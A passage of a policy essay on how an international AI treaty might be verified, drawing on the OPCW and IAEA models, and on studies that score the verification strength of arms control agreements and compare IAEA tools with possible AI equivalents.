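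In their study for Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour the OPCW as the institutional model, mainly because of how it involves industry. They would combine it with a permanent monitoring network like the nuclear test ban organisation's network of 337 facilities. The AI network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and the use of cloud computing.

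They also see where the chemical comparison fails. Sarin has no civilian use, but the same cluster can train a medical model and a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether a model is dangerous. Many chemicals used to make weapons do have civilian uses, though, so I would describe the difference slightly differently. A chemical inspector can identify a molecule from a sample, but no sample from a chip shows what it computed last month. AI also changes much faster than chemical weapons, on a cycle that Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate at 6 to 24 months.

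The chemical weapons ban may also owe less of its success to inspectors than it seems. Lamberth and Scharre argue that states gave up chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones, which are far more horrible, because chemical weapons are less valuable to them. Syria used chemical weapons and did not comply with OPCW inspections, and its main penalty under the treaty was losing certain rights and privileges. If governments come to value advanced AI as they value nuclear weapons, copying the OPCW's rules will not reproduce its results. The OPCW's procedures still seem the better guide to inspecting a private company, while nuclear safeguards seem better for tracking a scarce product from the factory onwards.

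### What made some treaties stricter than others

A second study from the Alva Myrdal Centre suggests how much access an AI treaty could obtain. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The score combines the number of verification mechanisms, how much access inspectors have, how independent they are, whether inspections happen automatically, what the rules say about satellites and other national means of monitoring, and how much of a weapon's life cycle they cover.

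| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.7 |
| New START | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 |
| 2015 Iran nuclear deal | 48.8 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were many exceptions. Wan and colleagues think the politics of the negotiations explain these exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks of each other, whereas agreements with many members tended to have weaker checks, even for equally dangerous weapons.

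Wan and colleagues chose the weights themselves, and the scores measure a treaty's provisions rather than what its inspectors caught. The Iran deal ranks fourth, even though the IAEA lost continuity of knowledge when Iran stopped complying. Still, the pattern is discouraging for a worldwide AI treaty and somewhat better for an agreement between the United States and China, if each has as much to hide and to gain as the other.

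Andersson Sundén and colleagues found a similar divide in their data. All ten clauses that forbid interference with satellites and other national means of monitoring, and all seven that forbid concealment from them, appear in treaties between two states. An AI treaty with many members would set a precedent by including such clauses. They could be valuable, because undeclared chips would be much harder to find if states were free to hide a data center's cooling equipment from satellites.

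For AI, Wan and colleagues expect reporting duties and agreed triggers for further checks to be more feasible than deep access to systems or training data. Krawec (2026) compared 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI equivalents in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* and reached a compatible result. Krawec rated a shared database of public information high for feasibility, but rated a confidential list of all the hardware in each data center low because no international body has the power to demand one.

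Every scheme of seals and inspections has to begin with such a list. Following Baker's advice to start with a limited system and expand it would make the first step easier, but the IAEA took about thirty years to expand its inspections from research reactors to undeclared sites. Even at the slowest estimated rate of algorithmic progress, an AI inspectorate would have to revise its definition of a significant quantity almost every year.
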